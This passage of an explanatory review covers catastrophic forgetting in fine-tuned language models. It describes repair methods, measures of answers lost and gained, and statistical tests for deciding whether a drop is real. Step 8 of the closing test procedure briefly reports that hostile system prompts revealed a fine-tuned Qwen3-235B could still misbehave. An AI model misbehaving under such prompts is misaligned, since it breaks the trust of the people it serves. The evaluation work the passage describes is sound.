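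The largest recovery came after training on medical questions, which had lowered Qwen's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 93.0% to 1.1%. Spectral Unforgetting raised the score to 81.6%, and the plain average raised it to 85.9%. Neither result shows that the damaged model could still do mathematics, because undoing all the changes from fine-tuning would restore the score to 93.0% even if fine-tuning had erased that ability entirely.

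The damaged model's results on MATH-500 are better evidence. The model still solved 26.4% of these competition problems, down from 53.2%, which it couldn't have done without knowing school mathematics. Much of the GSM8K collapse was therefore probably a failure to answer properly. Some of the gains also seem to come from a change in how the model answers. The same medical training raised HellaSwag from 50.6% to 87.8%, although medical questions teach little about how everyday scenes continue.

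### HyperRepair

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, left the fine-tuned weights alone and added a small side network. It reads the model's internal activity at six layers and calculates a correction just before the model chooses its next token:

corrected state = fine-tuned state + λ × correction

The gate λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the side network calculates from the prompt. Training pushes λ towards 1 on general questions and towards 0 on prompts from the new domain. When λ is 0, the model behaves exactly as it did after fine-tuning. With the correction always on, general scores were higher but scores on the new domain fell.

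Training a side network for every fine-tuned model would be slow, so the researchers trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to generate them. They first fine-tuned copies of the same starting model on nine domains and trained a side network for each copy. From these examples, the hypernetwork learned to produce a side network from a model's "fingerprint", a record of how fine-tuning had changed the model's average activity on 150 general prompts. For a model fine-tuned on a new domain, it generates a side network in under a minute.

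In the main test, on three new domains, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the starting models' average general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' domain score. The first figure sounds better than it is, because the fine-tuned models already had about 82% of the starting score. The repair closed roughly three-fifths of the gap. These are averages over the three domains, in per cent:

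| Model | Test | Starting model | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | All 15 tests | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 51.4 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| | MMLU | 71.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| | MATH | 39.3 | 12.3 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All 15 tests | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 54.7 | 44.5 | 52.6 |
| | MMLU | 64.0 | 28.3 | 31.7 |
| | MATH | 19.9 | 0.0 | 9.5 |

The repaired Qwen model scored 12 points higher on ARC-Challenge than the starting model, so the repair did more than recover lost abilities. Some of the improvement is new learning about the general tests, because the side networks and the hypernetwork trained on labelled examples for them, including 889 from ARC-Challenge and 21,752 for MMLU.

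Even so, the result on MATH suggests that Qwen still had much of its mathematical ability. The side network has fewer than 10 million parameters, far too few to hold the mathematics by itself, and it works from the fine-tuned model's activity. The repair uses the starting model only to calculate the fingerprint. Llama's MMLU score barely recovered. Fine-tuning may have erased knowledge, or Llama may have lost the link between a letter and its answer. The second explanation could account for why Llama kept far more of its score on ARC-Challenge, since standard test software compares the answer letters on MMLU and the full answers on ARC.

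### SFT-as-context

The third repair keeps the starting model in use. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with their starting models and found that general scores fell by 33.2 points on average. One model, trained to estimate nutrients from descriptions of meals, responded to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate.

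In this method, the fine-tuned model answers the question first. The starting model then receives the question and that answer, with an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. It then writes the final reply. The two models exchange only text, so the method needs no access to their weights.

| Test | Starting model | Fine-tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (new skill) | 11.3% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
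| IFEval, mathematics models | 71.3% | 52.7% | 69.8% |
| Questions in a conversation, coding models | 95.9% | 62.2% | 93.1% |
| Replying in the user's language, nutrition models | 77.3% | 1.9% | 73.7% |
| Recognising messages that aren't about food, nutrition models | 98.8% | 22.6% | 98.0% |

On average, the combination recovered 94.2% of the gap in general scores and kept 92.0% of the gains in the new skills. It also handled questions that need the abilities of both models. Given a description of a meal in another language, the fine-tuned model estimated the nutrients better but usually replied in the wrong language. The combination replied in the right language and kept most of the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

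This is almost no evidence of what the fine-tuned model remembers, because the starting model writes the final reply. The researchers also gave the fine-tuned nutrition models their own answers and the same instruction. The models replied in the right language only 1.3% of the time and recognised 17.9% of the messages that weren't about food. A second attempt was evidently not enough to restore the abilities, although some retraining might have been.

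The drawback is that two models have to answer every question. That can be worthwhile for a skill such as competition mathematics, which the starting model can't look up. For facts from a few thousand Wikipedia pages, giving the starting model the relevant page is simpler, and in the Trento study it led to better recall than fine-tuning.

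## Testing a fine-tuned model for lost abilities

Before repairing a model, its owner needs to know what fine-tuning damaged. Average scores can hide this damage because questions the model newly gets right can offset those it newly gets wrong. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* therefore compares models question by question.

### Answers lost and answers gained

The researchers, at the Tübingen AI Center, compared nearly 30 released models with the models their developers had trained them from. They used about 100 tests and subtests, and calculated two shares of all the questions:

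- Forgetting is the share that the earlier model answered correctly and the later model answered incorrectly.
- Backward transfer is the share that went from wrong to right.

Lucky guesses inflate both measures. Suppose two models don't know any of the answers and guess independently on questions with four options. The earlier model is right on 25% of the questions, and the later one is wrong on 75% of those, so 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75% of the questions flip from right to wrong and look forgotten.

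The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random from the k options. If its accuracy is a, its lucky guesses then make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions. The estimated share of questions that flip by chance is

chance flips = (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

The researchers subtract this from both measures and replace any negative result with zero. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, lucky guesses made up 6.7% of the questions before, and 30% of those, or 2%, should flip. A raw forgetting figure of 10% becomes 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

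The correction is rough. Suppose a model with 60% accuracy answers the same four-option test twice. By the same assumptions, it knows 46.7% of the answers and guesses the other 53.3%. If its guesses are independent each time, 10% of the questions change from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 5.3%, because it uses the error rate for all questions (40%) instead of the rate for guessed ones (75%). The model therefore appears to have forgotten 4.7% of the questions even though it hasn't changed. Real models often repeat the same guess, which lowers the estimate of forgetting.

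The Tübingen researchers checked the correction against a stricter count, which requires two runs of each model to agree on whether an answer is right. The two measures were highly correlated. The researchers believe further training hardly changed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, so the 1.3% of answers it lost and the 1.4% it gained give a rough noise level.

Under the same assumptions, the share of answers a model knew before fine-tuning is (ka − 1)/(k − 1). Llama 1B started at 40% on MMLU in the Trento study, so it knew about 20% of the answers and guessed another 20% correctly. Forgetting everything would lower its score by only 15 points, because it would still guess a quarter of the forgotten answers correctly.

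### Losses by type of training

The table gives the corrected figures as percentages, averaged over all test categories. The researchers call forgetting below 10% low, from 10% to 20% moderate, and above 20% high.

| Training | Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 8.0 | 4.2 |
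| | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction training | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
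| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Continued pretraining on code did little damage on average, but it changed many individual answers. The mathematics model's largest loss was in the liberal arts, where it lost 20.0% of its answers and gained only 1.6%. The paper's finding that larger models forget less fits the s1.1 models but not the Coder models, whose losses grew with model size up to 14 billion parameters and then fell.

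Instruction training brought larger gains, especially in mathematics. Some of these gains may come from the prompts, since the researchers gave base models solved examples and instruction-tuned models written directions. They also report particularly large losses in "culture", but that category contains only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations.

Among the reasoning models, those trained on one or two subjects usually forgot more than those trained on a mixture. Training on small datasets did little harm. SFT and reinforcement learning showed no systematic difference. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the released models also differ in size, data and starting point.

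Some of the largest losses are partly due to answer format. When the options were numbers, the Nemotron models sometimes replied with the number instead of the letter, or put the answer inside Python code. The researchers had another language model read the replies, which reduced the most extreme losses but left the overall trends unchanged. The instructions to that model included the correct answer, which may have led it to count too many unclear replies as correct.

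Merging did not reliably help. It combines the two models' weights as

merged weights = α × earlier weights + (1 − α) × later weights

Two merges of OpenThinker3 with its starting model lost 26% and 34% of the starting model's answers on MMLU, often because the merged models repeated words without ever answering. Merging worked better for the original OpenThinker, where the best version lost 3.6% and gained 4.6%.

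How far training moved the weights probably explains this. The change was 1.8% of the length of the original weight vector for OpenThinker, about 20% for OpenThinker3 and 87% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, where merging also failed. Averaging worked for Doll and colleagues and for Abro and Tahir, perhaps because their fine-tuning moved the weights less.

### How certain is a seven-point drop?

Suppose fine-tuning turns 9% of a test's answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. The score falls by seven points, but a different set of equally good questions would have given a slightly different result. With ℓ for the share lost, g for the share gained and N for the number of questions, the standard error is

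√((ℓ + g − (ℓ − g)²) / N)

With 1,400 questions, as in the Trento study's MMLU test, the standard error is √(0.1051/1,400), or 0.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true loss is probably between 5.3 and 8.7 points. With 100 questions, as in that study's SocialIQA test, the standard error would be 3.2 points and the interval would run from 0.6 to 13.4 points, making the same drop barely distinguishable from zero.

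A paired standard error is based on the difference between the two models' scores on each question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it over combining the standard errors of the two overall scores. If accuracy fell from 60% to 53% on 1,400 questions, combining the separate errors would give 1.9 points, twice the paired error.

With few flips, an exact calculation is safer. If a model hasn't really got worse, each flip is equally likely to go in either direction. On 100 questions there are 11 flips, and the probability that at least nine are losses is 3.3%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to 6.5%, so the drop is significant at the usual 5% threshold only if the tester was looking just for losses.

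*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applied this method, an exact McNemar test, to compressed models. Running Llama 3.1 8B Instruct again, or on different hardware, flipped 1.3–2.8% of its answers through harmless rounding differences. Two compressed versions each flipped about 9%. One lost no accuracy overall and the other lost 0.8 points, and the test flagged only the second. Flips therefore show that a model has changed, but only an excess of lost correct answers over gained ones shows that it has become less accurate.

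The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. A model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The Trento fact questions are also grouped, with ten per name, so a proper error estimate would treat each name's questions as a group.

Small tests can exaggerate a loss as well as hide one. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports scores for a model before and after an edit to its weights. The score fell by 2.6 points on 198 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but by 15.5 points on a 50-question version.

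### No significant drop

Suppose that on a 100-question test, a fine-tuned model misses five questions the original model got right and correctly answers two the original missed. This three-point drop isn't statistically significant, but the test is too small to rule out a true loss of seven points.

To show that a model is still good enough, the tester has to choose a tolerated loss in advance and then rule out a larger one. A common method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval and check that the whole interval stays above that limit. These invented results use a tolerated loss of two points:

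| Questions | Lost | Gained | Change in points | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 2% | −3.0 | −7.3 to +1.3 | Undecided |
| 1,400 | 9% | 2% | −7.0 | −8.4 to −5.6 | Loss too large |
| 14,000 | 4% | 3.5% | −0.5 | −0.9 to −0.1 | Real loss, but acceptable |

A full equivalence test, like the one Öncel and colleagues used, also rules out a gain larger than the margin.

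A drop can be statistically significant and still acceptable, as in the last row. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well within the chosen margin of ten. A ten-point margin would be far too wide for most work on forgetting.

The number of questions needed to rule out a loss of m or more is roughly

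N = 6.18 × share of flips / m²

This gives the tester an 80% chance of success if the model's true accuracy hasn't changed. At a flip rate of 11%, N is about 1,700 for a tolerated loss of two points and 6,800 for one point. The formula comes from *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), which uses it for two-sided equivalence and gives 2,164 questions for MMLU at a typical flip rate of 14%. That many questions give an 80% chance of ruling out a loss, but only a 60% chance of ruling out both a loss and a gain. Raising the latter to 80% would take about 3,000 questions.

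Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance. Choosing the margin afterwards makes the test meaningless, because any result fits within a wide enough margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from the data, so it treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be and does not claim equivalence.

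### Many benchmarks and many checkpoints

At the 5% significance level, an unchanged model has a 5% chance of appearing to get worse on any one benchmark. With 20 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Holm correction limits the chance of one or more false alarms across all the benchmarks to 5%. For each benchmark, the tester computes a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed. The tester then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 benchmarks, the smallest must be below 0.05/20 to count as evidence of a real drop, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value that fails and treats that drop and all the remaining ones as unproven.

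Kübler and colleagues suggest three ways to combine the benchmarks. Pooling all the flips works best when the damage is widespread. Testing only the largest drop, measured against its error and adjusted for the number of benchmarks, works best when one ability has suffered. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values, falls between the two. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.1 points overall and passed the pooled test (p = 0.21), but the largest-drop test flagged it (p = 0.014).

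Testing many checkpoints raises the same problem, since a tester who stops training at the first significant drop has many chances to be misled. Choosing the checkpoint with the best score also makes the loss look smaller than it is. Suppose ten checkpoints have each lost five points, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.9 points. On average, the best one will appear to have lost only 3.6 points. If the standard error is 3.2 points, it will appear to have lost almost nothing. Checkpoints tested on the same questions share some of their error, so this bias is usually smaller in practice.

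When every checkpoint is tested on the same questions, they all share any error from the choice of questions. If the test happens to contain many questions that the model easily loses the ability to answer, every checkpoint will show too large a drop, yet the curve can look smooth and convincing. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a training curve shows only the noise in the answers, not the noise from the choice of questions. In one comparison, averaging each question's results over five neighbouring checkpoints reduced the answer noise enough to double the strength of the evidence. However, averaging can make a sudden early drop harder to see.

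### A test procedure

The following steps combine these statistics with the problems found in earlier experiments.

1. Choose the benchmarks and the tolerated loss before training. A list fixed in advance would have stopped Zhang and colleagues from testing their forecasts only on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes.

2. Score the starting model with the same prompts, software and scoring program. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* found that its code models seemed to forget far more when the prompt contained no solved examples. A starting score near chance is another warning. *Aletheia* (2026), a paper on LoRA, lists Llama 3.1 70B at 22.7% on MMLU, below the level of guessing, both before and after fine-tuning and counts this as no forgetting. It also helps to run the starting model twice and to include a deliberately damaged copy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition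 Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses similar controls to check that a test stays quiet when nothing has changed and reacts when something has.

3. Test often in the first epoch. The Trento tables have no fine-tuning results before epoch 2, so they can't show when the damage began. With 4,500 steps per epoch, tests after 50, 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 steps would cover the early period well. A random sample of 500 questions is enough to notice a collapse. Kübler and colleagues shortened a test by removing questions whose results never changed in ten noisy runs, but that is risky after fine-tuning, because it removes the facts the model knew best.

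4. Include tasks with written answers. MMLU alone would have missed the damage in the bar exam run by Joshi and colleagues.

5. Score multiple-choice questions both by the written answer and by the probabilities of the options. Doing both would have helped to explain the falling scores in the Trento study. Probabilities can also be less noisy. In an example by Miller, using the probability of the right answer as the score cut the variance by two-thirds compared with grading one randomly sampled answer. This works only when the model answers without writing out its reasoning first.

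6. Count unreadable answers separately. Singh changed only the rule for finding the answer in a model's replies, and its score on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A tester who reported right, wrong and unreadable answers would have spotted the problem at once. Unreadable answers should stay in the total, since a reply that nobody can use is still a failure.

7. Repeat the fine-tuning with other random seeds. Question-level errors don't include differences between training runs, and *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found a statistically significant difference between two runs that used the same configuration and different seeds. The variation can be enormous. In *Least but not Last* (2026), one fine-tuning method averaged 33% on GSM8K over four runs with a standard deviation of 34.5 points, because training had become unstable in some of them. A single run could have made the method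 look excellent or useless.

8. Keep a final set of questions that plays no part in choosing the settings or the checkpoint, and use it once. It should include different kinds of prompt as well as new questions. Schreiber and Goldstein needed hostile system prompts to reveal that their early-stopped Qwen3-235B could still misbehave.

The tester should save every answer with its question number, because averages don't show which answers changed between right and wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results for 5,000 questions but hadn't linked them across conditions, so a paired test was impossible and its claim of equivalence was tentative. Once the answers are linked, the statistics take little extra work. Kübler and colleagues provide a script for the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, and *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for comparing models question by question.
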